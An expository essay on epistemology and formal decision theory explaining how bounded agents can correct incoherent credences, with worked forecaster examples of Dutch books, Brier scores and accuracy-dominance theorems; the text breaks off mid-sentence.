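# How agents with limited computation should correct inconsistent beliefs

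## Inconsistent beliefs and agents with limited computation

An agent's beliefs are inconsistent when they cannot all be right. Suppose a forecaster says in the morning that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8, and in the afternoon, with no new information, that the chance of no rain is 0.4. The two probabilities should add up to 1, because it will either rain or not, but they add up to 1.2. At least one must be wrong, but the forecaster cannot tell which from the sum alone. A real forecaster also has thousands of other beliefs, and lacks the time and memory to check them all against each other. Philosophers, statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists have all studied how such an agent should correct its beliefs.

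### Credences and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. The forecaster has a credence of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. Most philosophers in the Bayesian tradition, which studies how strongly one should believe things and how evidence should change that strength, hold that credences ought to obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats this as one of the tradition's two core norms, the other being a rule for learning from evidence. There are three axioms:

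- No credence is below 0.
- A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it will not", has credence 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

Together, the last two axioms require the credences in rain and in no rain to sum to 1. Credences are coherent if they fit some probability distribution, and incoherent otherwise. This definition allows gaps. A forecaster with no opinion about snow in Peru is still coherent, as long as someone could coherently add a credence about it without changing the others.

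Incoherence among credences differs from contradiction among full beliefs, the all-or-nothing beliefs that people report when they say "it will rain tomorrow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) illustrates both with the novelist George Eliot. Someone who believes that she wrote more than six novels and also that she wrote fewer than four has contradictory full beliefs, at least one of which is false. Someone who is more confident that she wrote more than six than that she wrote more than five has incoherent credences, because any number above six is also above five. Neither credence is false, and each could be part of a coherent set, so the problem is holding them together.

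An agent can have inconsistent full beliefs even when its credences are coherent. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, one of which will win, it is coherent to have a credence of 0.999 that each ticket will lose. But if the agent fully believes whatever it is at least 99 percent sure of, it will believe of each ticket that it will lose, and those thousand beliefs cannot all be true. Correcting full beliefs is therefore a different task from correcting credences, although the word "inconsistency" is used for both faults.

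### Two things wrong with 0.8 and 0.4

The older complaint against incoherent credences is about betting. Suppose the forecaster treats a credence as a fair price, so that $80 is fair for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and $40 is fair for a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. Anyone who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $120 and pays out $100 whatever the weather:

100 − 80 − 40 = −20.

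A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together are certain to lose the agent money. The Dutch book argument goes back to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem behind it, that betting prices which break the probability axioms always allow a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that prices which obey the axioms never allow one.

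The forecaster may never lose the $20, because they can decline to bet or may never meet anyone who notices the opportunity. A forecaster who sold both tickets at the same prices would also be certain to gain $20. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this symmetry to build a mock "Czech book" argument for incoherence, and then showed how to restate the original argument so that it avoids the parody. Even so, a Dutch book is at best a practical reason to avoid incoherence, and many philosophers wanted a reason that had to do with truth.

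That reason comes from measuring how far credences are from the truth. Count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the credences and these truth values, and a lower score is more accurate. For the forecaster it comes to

The total squared error is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.20 if it rains, and (0.8 − 0)² + (0.4 − 1)² = 1.00 if it does not.

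Now compare credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. They score 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it does not, which is better by 0.02 in either case. One set of credences accuracy-dominates another if it is more accurate however the world turns out, and 0.7 and 0.3 dominate 0.8 and 0.4 in this sense. (They are also the closest coherent pair by squared distance, which makes them the nearest coherent correction under that measure.)

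A forecaster can score poorly on a single day without being at fault. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic imagines a forecaster, Alice, who has good evidence for her credence of 0.7 in rain in Seattle in November, but the day turns out dry. Her credence was inaccurate only because of bad luck. The forecaster with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 cannot blame bad luck, because 0.7 and 0.3 would have done at least as well in any weather.

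Why square the differences? With some other measures an agent would do well to report something other than what it believes. Suppose an agent's probability for rain is *p* and it reports *x*. Its expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *x* equals *p*. A measure of inaccuracy with this property, under which an agent with a given probability expects to score best by reporting that probability, is a proper scoring rule. Plain distance from the truth lacks the property. An agent with probability 0.8 expects an error of 0.32 if it reports 0.8 and only 0.20 if it reports 1, so plain distance rewards exaggeration. The Brier score is the best known of the proper rules, though there are many others.

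Contradictory full beliefs fail a similar test. Suppose a true belief gains *R* points and a false one loses *W*, where *W* is larger than *R*. Someone who fully believes both that it will rain and that it will not scores *R* − *W*, which is below zero. Someone who suspends judgment on both scores zero, and so is certain to do better. The argument fails if *R* is larger than *W*, so unlike the Brier argument, it has to assume some caution about error.

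### The ideal agent

Philosophers often approach these questions by considering an agent that never makes such mistakes. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, describes an ideally rational agent as a thinker who does not know everything but reasons perfectly from what it does know. It has no wishful beliefs, and it respects its evidence and the logical relations among all the claims on which it has an opinion. On the standard picture, such an agent is coherent and is certain of every logical truth it considers, however long the proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. It follows from the probability axioms, which require credence 1 in logical truths because they hold in every possible case.

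A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computation, so it cannot check all its beliefs against each other. Every person and every computer is a bounded agent, and small examples show how far they are from perfect coherence. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers the reader £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the reader already accepts, so a coherent reader would be sure of it at once. Memory is just as much of a problem. If an agent has opinions on just 50 logically independent propositions, a complete probability distribution has to cover 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, which is more than a quadrillion. There are shortcuts, such as assuming that some propositions have no bearing on others, but these assumptions are often false.

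Even with more hardware and unlimited time, a machine would have no general method for meeting the standard, because no procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this limit in its discussion of Dutch books.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why requiring an agent to respect only the obvious logical relations is an unstable compromise. The requirement has some appeal, since it would be odd to excuse somebody who was more confident that tomorrow will be sunny and windy than that it will be sunny. But suppose each line of a proof obviously follows from the one before. If an agent's credence never drops from one line to the next, then its credence in the last line is at least as high as its credence in the first. So an agent that respects every obvious step also respects the entailment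 from the first line to the last, which may be far from obvious. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, find the same difficulty across the literature, where some proposals only replace logical omniscience with another logical idealization and others give up logical competence altogether.

The idealization also leads to bad verdicts about action. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has left the answer on a note within Watson's reach. It is obviously reasonable for Watson to look. But standard decision theory models him as already certain of the answer, so it implies that even the tiny effort of looking would be wasted.

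### The objection that nobody can comply

If ought implies can, then agents are not bound by norms they cannot meet. Agents with limited computation cannot be coherent, so it seems false that they ought to be. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this objection, "all human beings" are counterexamples to the Bayesian norms.

Part of the answer is that criticizing someone does not always imply that they could do better. Christensen observes that when people call a man with paranoid delusions irrational, they do not mean that he could stop having them. Coherence can therefore still be a standard for judging beliefs, even if no one can meet it. But if every human being is irrational all the time, calling someone irrational does not distinguish a careful forecaster from a careless one.

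Zynda (1996) gives a better reply in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, arguing that coherence can guide imperfect thinkers, provided that we can make sense of better and worse approximations to it. A machinist's specification for a cylindrical part is useful even though no lathe will ever turn out a perfect cylinder, because it determines which of two imperfect parts is better and gives the workshop a reason to improve its tools. Christensen makes a similar comparison with cars, none of which will ever be perfectly efficient, though some come closer than others.

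A rounder machine part is better because it fits its housing and runs with less friction. Applying the same reasoning to beliefs requires a measure of how close credences are to coherence, and a reason to think that being closer does some good. The usual measure is the degree of incoherence, which is the distance from an agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones under a stated measure of distance. By squared distance, credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain have a degree of incoherence of 0.02, while credences of 0.8 and 0.25 have one of 0.00125. It is not obvious that the second pair is better because it is closer to coherence. It is more accurate than the first if it rains, but less accurate if it stays dry, because it gives less credence to dry weather.

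The comparison with the lathe is also imperfect because a machinist who finds a bump on the part knows where to cut, while the forecaster knows only that two numbers add up to 0.2 too much, not how much to lower each one.

### Judging beliefs and advising the believer

A standard for judging beliefs differs from advice on how to improve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates what ought to be from what an agent ought to do. It ought to be the case that a forecaster's credences sum to 1, but it does not follow that the forecaster ought to fix them immediately, since the forecaster may not have noticed the problem. Psychologists who study judgment draw much the same distinction. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Baron (2012) calls the standards by which researchers evaluate judgments normative models, and the designs by which people might improve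 them prescriptive models. Somebody who gives one competitor a 0.6 chance of winning and a rival 0.7 violates a normative model, but the model does not specify how to correct the error. Baron warns that using the standard as a set of instructions can be self-defeating, because a bounded agent may lose more from the time it spends calculating than it gains from the improved answer.

The accuracy argument and the Dutch book argument both evaluate beliefs, and they show that 0.8 and 0.4 is a bad pair to have. Advice for the forecaster must also cover whether to correct the pair, which belief to change, by how much, and when to stop.

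Whether an agent should correct an inconsistency depends partly on how long the correction would take, since time spent reasoning about the weather can't be spent on anything else. It also depends on whether the coherent belief would be more reasonable. Christensen describes someone who proves a theorem and checks the proof several times, but remembers past mistakes in balancing a checkbook. Coherence requires complete certainty in the theorem if it is true, but a little doubt seems wiser given those past mistakes.

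A forecaster who decides to act could restore coherence by lowering the credence in rain from 0.8 to 0.6, or the credence in no rain from 0.4 to 0.2. If the 0.8 came from a weather service and the 0.4 from a glance out of the window, most people would change the 0.4, but the axioms do not favor the weather service. They do not favor small changes either, since credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain would also be coherent. The forecaster therefore has to choose which belief to change using something besides coherence, such as where each number came from and how reliable that source has been.

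The direction of the change doesn't determine its size. The forecaster might subtract 0.1 from each number to remove the incoherence, or subtract only 0.05 and leave some incoherence until better information arrives.

Correcting one conflict can create another. Suppose the forecaster also has a credence of 0.65 in heavy rain, which is consistent with the original 0.8 in rain. Lowering the credence in rain to 0.6 resolves the first conflict but creates a new one, because heavy rain is now more probable than rain. This is a local correction, meaning one that changes only the beliefs in one detected conflict without checking the others they bear on. A bounded agent can seldom make any other kind, because the number of combinations it would have to check can double with every proposition it adds.

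## Proofs that some corrections are guaranteed to help

Every incoherent set of credences has some correction that is certain to improve its total accuracy. For example, the forecaster's total accuracy is certain to improve if the credences move from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. An agent that makes only part of the correction also improves its total accuracy. The proofs rest on assumptions about how to measure accuracy, and a single credence can still become less accurate even though the total improves.

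### The accuracy theorem

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gave the earliest version of the proof. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, presents it as a game in which a miser receives a dollar and names a number for each of several propositions. The miser then pays back a fraction of the dollar equal to the average squared difference between these numbers and the propositions' truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). De Finetti proved that if the numbers break the probability axioms, there are other numbers that obey the axioms and would have the miser pay less whichever propositions are true. In Joyce's example, the miser names 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation, and pays 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 cents if it is false. With 0.7 and 0.3, the miser would pay 9 cents or 49 cents.

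Joyce used the same idea to argue that needless inaccuracy is a fault in an agent's beliefs even when no money is at stake. The argument depends on saying which measures of accuracy are reasonable. Joyce proposed constraints on these measures in 1998, but conceded in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) that some lacked a good justification and that together they were much stronger than the result needed.

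Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the theorem for any scoring rule that is proper and continuous, which means that a small change in a credence makes only a small change in its score. They assumed a finite list of propositions and a total penalty that is the sum of the penalties on each. On those assumptions:

- If a set of credences is incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible case.
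- If a set of credences is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible case.

The first part would be a weak argument for coherence without the second, because another pair of numbers might dominate 0.7 and 0.3 as well, and the forecaster would then have no reason to settle on them.

The scoring rule has to be proper. Suppose the forecaster measured inaccuracy by distance from the truth. Credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain would have a total error of 0.6 if it rains and 1.4 if it does not. The coherent credences 0.7 and 0.3 would have the same total errors. No coherent pair could do better in both cases, because the totals for any coherent pair also add up to 2 across the two cases.

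Worse, under plain distance a contradictory set of beliefs can dominate a sensible set of credences, which is a good reason to reject plain distance as a measure of accuracy. In an example of Joyce's, someone who thinks a die is fair has a credence of 5/6 in each of the six propositions "it will not land on 1", "it will not land on 2", and so on. Their total error is about 1.67 whichever face comes up. Someone certain of all six propositions would always have a total error of 1, although the six cannot all be true.

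The assumption that penalties add up across beliefs is less important. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) contains an argument for coherence from much weaker conditions. Someone who thinks that the accuracy of a set of beliefs isn't just the sum of the accuracy of each belief can therefore still accept a version of the theorem.

### The nearest point on a line

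For two propositions, the proof uses only school geometry. Each pair of credences is a point in a plane, with the credence in rain on the horizontal axis and the credence in no rain on the vertical axis. Rain is the point (1, 0), because "rain" is then true and "no rain" is false, and dry weather is the point (0, 1). The coherent pairs are the points on the line segment between them. The forecaster's pair, (0.8, 0.4), lies above this segment.

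The Brier score is the squared distance from the forecaster's point to whichever end of the line turns out to be the truth. Now drop a perpendicular from (0.8, 0.4) to the line. It lands at (0.7, 0.3), and its squared length is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The perpendicular, the stretch of line from its foot to one end, and the forecaster's distance from that end form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras,

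0.20 = 0.18 + 0.02 if it rains, and 1.00 = 0.98 + 0.02 if it does not.

The foot of the perpendicular is closer to both ends of the line than the forecaster's point is, and the squared distance to each end falls by the same amount. Joyce's miser, at (0.6, 0.2), is the forecaster's mirror image across the line. The miser's credences add up to less than 1 and the forecaster's to more than 1, but the nearest coherent pair is the same for both.

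Few other coherent pairs offer any guarantee. A pair of *x* in rain and 1 − *x* in no rain scores 2(1 − *x*)² if it rains and 2*x*² if it does not. To beat 0.20 in the first case and 1.00 in the second, *x* has to lie between about 0.684 and 0.707. Lowering only the credence in rain, to 0.6, restores coherence but makes the total score worse if it rains. Lowering only the credence in no rain, to 0.2, makes it worse if it stays dry. (Rescaling both numbers so that they add up to 1, which gives about 0.67 and 0.33, just misses the range.)

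With more propositions, the line becomes a solid shape whose corners are the consistent ways for the propositions to be true or false. The perpendicular still meets the shape at the nearest coherent point, but the gain can now differ depending on which propositions are true. Predd and colleagues consider credences of 0.95 in one event and 0.55 in a wider event that includes it. The first event could be heavy rain and the second rain. The nearest coherent credences by squared distance are 0.75 in each.

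| What happens | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.75 and 0.75 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The squared distance between the two sets of credences is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and the gain is never smaller than that. The proof by Predd and colleagues uses a general inequality of this kind. If *c* is an incoherent set of credences and *c*\* is the nearest coherent set, then in every possible case

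penalty of *c* − penalty of *c*\* ≥ distance from *c* to *c*\*.

The Brier score uses squared distance. Every other proper scoring rule uses its own Bregman divergence, which is the extra penalty that someone with credences *c*\* would expect from holding *c* instead. The inequality still holds for these divergences, even though, unlike ordinary distances, they can differ depending on which of the two points comes first.

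The choice of scoring rule can therefore change which correction counts as nearest. The logarithmic score penalizes an agent by minus the logarithm of the credence it gave to the truth. Under this score, the coherent pair nearest to 0.8 and 0.4 is about 0.71 and 0.29, slightly different from the Brier score's 0.7 and 0.3. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 would still guarantee a better logarithmic score.

### Going only part of the way

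The accuracy theorem compares incoherent credences with coherent ones, so it does not show whether a partial correction is worth making. Staffel (2015) observed in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* that the standard theory classifies credences only as coherent or incoherent, which makes the objection that nobody can meet its demand for coherence especially pressing.

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, tied the degree of incoherence to accuracy. They choose a proper scoring rule and use its divergence to measure the distance to the nearest coherent credences. With the Brier score, the forecaster's degree of incoherence is the 0.02 found above.

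They then proved that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. Suppose an agent moves a fraction *λ* of the way along the straight path from its credences *c* to the nearest coherent set *c*\*, so that its new credences are

(1 − *λ*)*c* + *λc*\*.

Any such step, however short, lowers the degree of incoherence and improves the total score in every possible case.

The result holds for scoring rules that are continuous, proper, additive and also convex. A rule is convex if the penalty for a mixture of two credences is never higher than the same mixture of their penalties. The penalty at *c*\* is lower than the penalty at *c* in every case, so any mixture of the two penalties is also lower than the penalty at *c*, and the penalty for the mixed credences is no higher than that mixture. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are convex, but the spherical score, another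 well-known proper rule, is not. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable measure of accuracy must be convex.

The forecaster's gain from a partial correction under the Brier score is 0.02 × (1 − (1 − *λ*)²).

| Credences in rain and no rain | Share of the path | Score if it rains | Score if it does not | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | none | 0.2000 | 1.0000 | 0 |
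| 0.79 and 0.39 | one tenth | 0.1962 | 0.9962 | 0.0038 |
| 0.75 and 0.35 | half | 0.1850 | 0.9850 | 0.0150 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | all | 0.1800 | 0.9800 | 0.0200 |

Half the correction secures three quarters of the gain, and the first tenth secures nearly a fifth, so an agent that has to stop early still gets more than a proportional share. Correcting somewhat too much also helps. A forecaster who subtracts 0.15 from each number instead of 0.1 ends up with 0.65 and 0.25, which score exactly as well as 0.75 and 0.35. Subtracting the full 0.2 from each gives 0.6 and 0.2, which removes the whole gain.

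### The total can improve while a single credence gets worse

The guarantee applies to the total squared error of the two credences. Suppose the forecaster moves from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. If it rains, the error on "rain" rises from 0.04 to 0.09, but the total falls because the error on "no rain" drops further, from 0.16 to 0.09. If it stays dry, the error on "rain" falls by 0.15 and the error on "no rain" rises by 0.13. Either way, one of the two credences ends up further from the truth.

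This matters if the forecaster uses one credence much more than the other, for example by always consulting the credence in rain when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. One remedy is to give errors in that credence more weight in the total. De Finetti's result, in the form Joyce states it, holds for any squared-error score with positive weights, so it does not determine which weights to use. If errors about "rain" count three times as much as errors about "no rain", the nearest coherent pair becomes 0.75 and 0.25, and the credence in rain moves by only 0.05.

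Additive scores also let a bounded agent improve its total accuracy without checking all its beliefs. When the agent finds a conflict between a few beliefs, it can move them toward the nearest coherent values for those beliefs alone. This improves its total score on them in every case and leaves its other scores unchanged. Its total accuracy is therefore certain to improve, even if the correction creates a new conflict with a belief the agent did not check.

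The improvement may be tiny compared with what correcting more beliefs would bring. *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) gives an example that can be applied to weather. Suppose a forecaster has credences of 0.51 in rain with wind, 0.5 in rain without wind, and 0.8 in rain. The first two conflict because they add up to 1.01, and rain can't come both with and without wind. Neither conflicts with the 0.8 on its own. Correcting only the first two would lower each by 0.005, but together they would then imply that rain is certain, which contradicts the 0.8. The nearest coherent credences for all three are 0.44, 0.43 and 0.87. Each differs from the original by 0.07, fourteen times the size of the smaller correction.

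De Bona and Finger used this example to show that no measure of inconsistency can meet three natural requirements at once:

- The measure is zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent.
- A small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the measure.
- Removing a belief that belongs to no minimal conflict leaves the measure unchanged. (A minimal conflict is an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any one member is taken away.)

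As the 0.51 approaches 0.5, the inconsistency in the only minimal conflict approaches zero, yet the three beliefs together remain badly inconsistent. Measures based on distance fail the third requirement, which seems the right one to give up because the 0.8 clearly affects how much correction is needed.

### Betting losses shrink along the same path

The forecaster with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 also faces a Dutch book, and a correction should reduce the sure loss. Doubling every stake would double the loss, so comparing different agents' losses requires a limit on the size of the bets. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021), a paper mainly about learning from new evidence, caps each stake at 1. The largest sure loss an agent can then suffer equals the smallest total absolute change that would make its credences coherent. For the forecaster this is 0.20, which corresponds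 to the $20 loss on $100 tickets.

The sure loss alone does not determine how to correct the credences. Lowering "rain" by 0.2, lowering "no rain" by 0.2, and lowering each by 0.1 all remove the same loss with the same total change, but only the last is certain to improve the Brier score. In general, the coherent credences nearest in absolute distance can differ from those nearest by the distance measure associated with a proper scoring rule, so one might worry that an agent has to choose between reducing betting losses and improving accuracy.

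In 2018 De Bona and Staffel showed that an agent can approach coherence in a way that both improves accuracy and reduces sure loss. If an agent moves a fraction *λ* of the way along a straight line toward any coherent credences, its absolute distance from coherence falls by at least that fraction, and so does its largest sure loss. The straight path to the nearest coherent credences under a convex proper score is one such line, and moving along it is also guaranteed to improve accuracy. The forecaster's sure loss falls from 0.20 to 0.10 at the halfway point, and to zero at the end.

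The agreement is even closer when exactly one proposition in a list must be true, as with "rain" and "no rain". De Bona and Staffel proved that in this case the coherent credences nearest by an additive proper score are also among the nearest in absolute distance.

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Staffel built a general account on results like these. The strategy is to identify a benefit of coherent credences, show that an agent can have more or less of it, and then choose a measure of distance from coherence on which moving closer brings more of it. Accuracy and protection from Dutch books are two such benefits.

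### An objection from a biased coin

Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts Staffel's strategy but objects to measuring practical value by protection from Dutch books. His objection starts with an example in which Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. Joshua's credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2.

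The coherent credences nearest to Joshua's 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving to them would improve his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands, and would remove his exposure to Dutch books. But this would be foolish, because he knows that the chances are 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. Suppose he moves only halfway. Moving halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 gives him credences of 0.35 and 0.35, with an expected Brier score of 0.545 given the known chances. Moving halfway to the chances gives him 0.2 and 0.5, with an expected score of 0.41. If the coin lands heads, the second correction will score worse than no correction, but Joshua has good reason to expect it to score better.

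Joyce, whom Konek quotes, responds to this kind of case by saying that pointing out a dominating alternative does not amount to recommending it. One can say that Churchill, Manitoba, has better weather than Vostok, Antarctica, in every season without advising anyone to move to Churchill. Joshua's credences are faulty because an alternative dominates them, but he should use his evidence to decide what to replace them with.

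Staffel largely agrees. *Unsettled Thoughts* recommends the direct path only to an agent with no information that favors revising one credence over another. So the proofs don't establish that the forecaster should move to 0.7 and 0.3. If the 0.8 came from a weather service and the 0.4 from a glance out of the window, 0.8 and 0.2 may well be a better correction, even though they would score worse than the original pair on a dry day.

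Konek's objection goes further, because moving toward the nearest coherent credences can also lead Joshua to act worse. Imagine he has to choose between two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Gamble G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

Gamble G is better if the probability of heads is below 1/3. Joshua picks G if he consults his credence of 0.2 in heads, but he picks F if he first raises that credence to 0.5. Raising his credence in tails from 0.2 to 0.5 does not make up for this, because he would need a credence above 2/3 in tails to pick G on that basis. So the correction protects him from Dutch books but leaves him with worse guidance. Konek also points out that, judged by the known chances, credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails would guide Joshua at least as well as 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options that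 depends on the coin, even though a bookmaker could exploit them for a very small sum.

Konek therefore proposes to measure the practical value of credences by how well they guide action. For each possible choice between two options, the measure records how far the payoff of the option the agent's credence recommends falls short of the best available payoff. It then averages these shortfalls over all such choices, giving more weight to the ones the agent is more likely to face. Under weak assumptions, this average is a proper scoring rule. The theorem of Predd and colleagues then implies that every incoherent agent has some coherent alternative with a smaller average shortfall in every possible case.

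The agent now has two proper scores to improve, one for accuracy and one for guidance, and the best direction under one may not be the best under the other. Each score of this type corresponds to a way of weighting choices by their tipping points, where a tipping point is the credence at which one option overtakes the other. Let *r*(*t*) be the weight that one score gives to choices with tipping point *t*, divided by the weight the other score gives them. For a credence of *x* in a proposition and *y* in its negation, with *x* + *y* above 1, Konek proved that some small step toward coherence is certain to improve both scores exactly when

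*xy* / ((1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)) is larger than both *r*(*x*)/*r*(*y*) and *r*(*y*)/*r*(*x*).

When the credences add up to less than 1, the left side must instead be smaller than both ratios. The Brier score is similar enough to the logarithmic and spherical scores to pass this test when paired with either. The logarithmic and spherical scores can fail it when paired with each other. At credences of 0.9 and 0.2, the left side is 2.25 and the larger ratio on the right is about 2.35, so no step is certain to improve both scores. The forecaster's credences of 0.8 and 0.4 pass even with this pair, because the left side is about 2.67 and the larger ratio is about 2.24.

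Konek's amended argument relies on the Similarity Postulate, the assumption that a single agent's reasonable measures of accuracy and guidance always pass the test. Konek does not fully defend this postulate, and it is not obviously true, because the weights in the guidance score depend on which choices the agent is likely to face, and those can change from day to day. The proof also covers only a single proposition and its negation. The amended argument therefore gives a narrower guarantee than the one for accuracy alone, but it better explains why coherence is useful in practice, because everyone has to act on their beliefs, while very few people meet a bookmaker who has studied their credences.

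### Less incoherent does not always mean more accurate

All these guarantees apply only to moves in particular directions. Two sets of credences chosen at random will usually not lie on the same direct path, and then the less incoherent set can be less accurate. Credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.25 in no rain are closer to coherence than 0.8 and 0.4, but if it stays dry their inaccuracy is 1.2025, compared with 1.00 for the other pair. Even fully coherent credences can be very inaccurate. A forecaster who was certain of rain would be perfectly coherent but would have an inaccuracy of 2 on a dry day. De Bona and Staffel describe the aims of being less incoherent and being more accurate as compatible but not equivalent.

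For any continuous, additive, proper score, an agent's degree of incoherence equals the largest improvement in accuracy it could guarantee by changing its beliefs. For the forecaster with 0.8 and 0.4, that improvement is 0.02.

Half of the proof is already in place, because moving to the nearest coherent credences gains at least that distance in every case. It remains to show that no other correction can guarantee more. Take the average score of each pair of credences, counting rain with a weight of 0.7 and dry weather with a weight of 0.3. The original credences average

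0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.44.

Because the Brier score is proper, no credences can do better on this average than 0.7 and 0.3 themselves, which get

0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42.

Therefore no correction can gain more than 0.02 on average, so none can gain more than 0.02 in both kinds of weather. The same reasoning works for any number of propositions, where the weights come from the nearest coherent credences.

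It follows that any correction that is certain to improve accuracy by some amount also lowers the degree of incoherence by at least that amount. But a correction can lower the degree of incoherence without being certain to improve accuracy, as the pair 0.8 and 0.25 shows, because a lower degree means only that the agent is missing out on a smaller certain improvement.

Concluding that less incoherent credences are always better in some respect requires the further principle that passing up a small certain improvement is better than passing up a large one. This principle has some appeal, since someone who turns down a free $90 seems to make a worse mistake than someone who turns down a free $1. But the first person may still be richer if they started with more money, and likewise the more incoherent forecaster may still have more accurate credences. It remains an open question whether ranking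 agents by the size of one avoidable mistake should count for anything when accuracy is the only goal.

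## Counterexamples: corrections that leave beliefs worse

The forecaster with credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain can make them coherent with simple arithmetic. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 is certain to improve the total Brier score, but other corrections that look just as sensible lack this guarantee. The forecaster could trust one number and adjust the other, rescale both, or fix conflicts one at a time as they come up. Each of these can make the forecaster's beliefs less accurate.

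### Trusting one belief and making the other fit

Suppose the forecaster keeps the credence of 0.8 in rain and lowers the credence in no rain from 0.4 to 0.2. The new credences are coherent, so no bookmaker can exploit them. But if it stays dry, the forecaster's score worsens from 1.00 to 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Keeping the credence of 0.4 in no rain and lowering the credence in rain to 0.6 worsens the score if it rains.

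| Credences in rain and no rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 (original) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Whether either correction is worth making depends on the chance of rain. Call it *p*. Keeping the 0.8 improves the score by 0.12 if it rains and worsens it by 0.28 if it does not, so the average improvement is

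0.12*p* − 0.28(1 − *p*) = 0.40*p* − 0.28,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.7. Keeping the 0.4 helps on average only if *p* is below 0.7. Unless the chance is exactly 0.7, one of the two corrections helps and the other does harm, and the forecaster can't tell which from the original numbers.

The trusted belief doesn't have to be exactly right. The nearest coherent correction, which takes 0.1 off each credence, gains 0.02 in any weather. On average, keeping the 0.8 gains more than that when *p* is above 0.75, and keeping the 0.4 gains more when *p* is below 0.65. Between those values, the nearest coherent correction is the best of the three. So the forecaster needs some outside reason to trust one number, such as knowing how large each source's errors tend to be. Konek's Joshua had such a reason because he knew his coin's bias, but a forecaster who keeps the 0.8 because it came first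 does not.

### Rescaling so that the total is one

A forecaster with no reason to trust either number more might divide both by their total. That gives 0.8/1.2 = 0.667 for rain and 0.4/1.2 = 0.333 for no rain, which keeps rain twice as probable as no rain. But if it rains, the rescaled credences score 0.333² + 0.333² = 0.222, which is worse than the original 0.20. Rescaling lowers the credence in rain by 0.133 and the credence in no rain by only 0.067, so on a rainy day the credence in the true proposition falls twice as much as the credence in the false one.

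This is a failure by the standard of the Brier score, and other standards are available. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares two ways of finding the nearest coherent credences. One uses squared distance. The other uses the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, which comes from information theory, where it measures how much someone learns by moving from one probability distribution to another. The divergence from coherent credences *c*\* to incoherent credences *c* is the sum, over all the propositions, of

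*c*\* ln(*c*\*/*c*) − *c*\* + *c*.

Pettigrew proved that when exactly one of *n* propositions must be true, the two measures lead to two familiar rules:

- Under squared distance, new credence = old credence + (1 − total)/*n*.
- Under the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, new credence = old credence / total.

Rescaling is therefore a nearest coherent correction too, under a different measure of distance. It also comes with its own guarantee. Each divergence yields a measure of inaccuracy, which is the divergence from the truth values to the agent's credences. For the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, someone with a credence of *x* in the true proposition and *y* in the false one has an inaccuracy of

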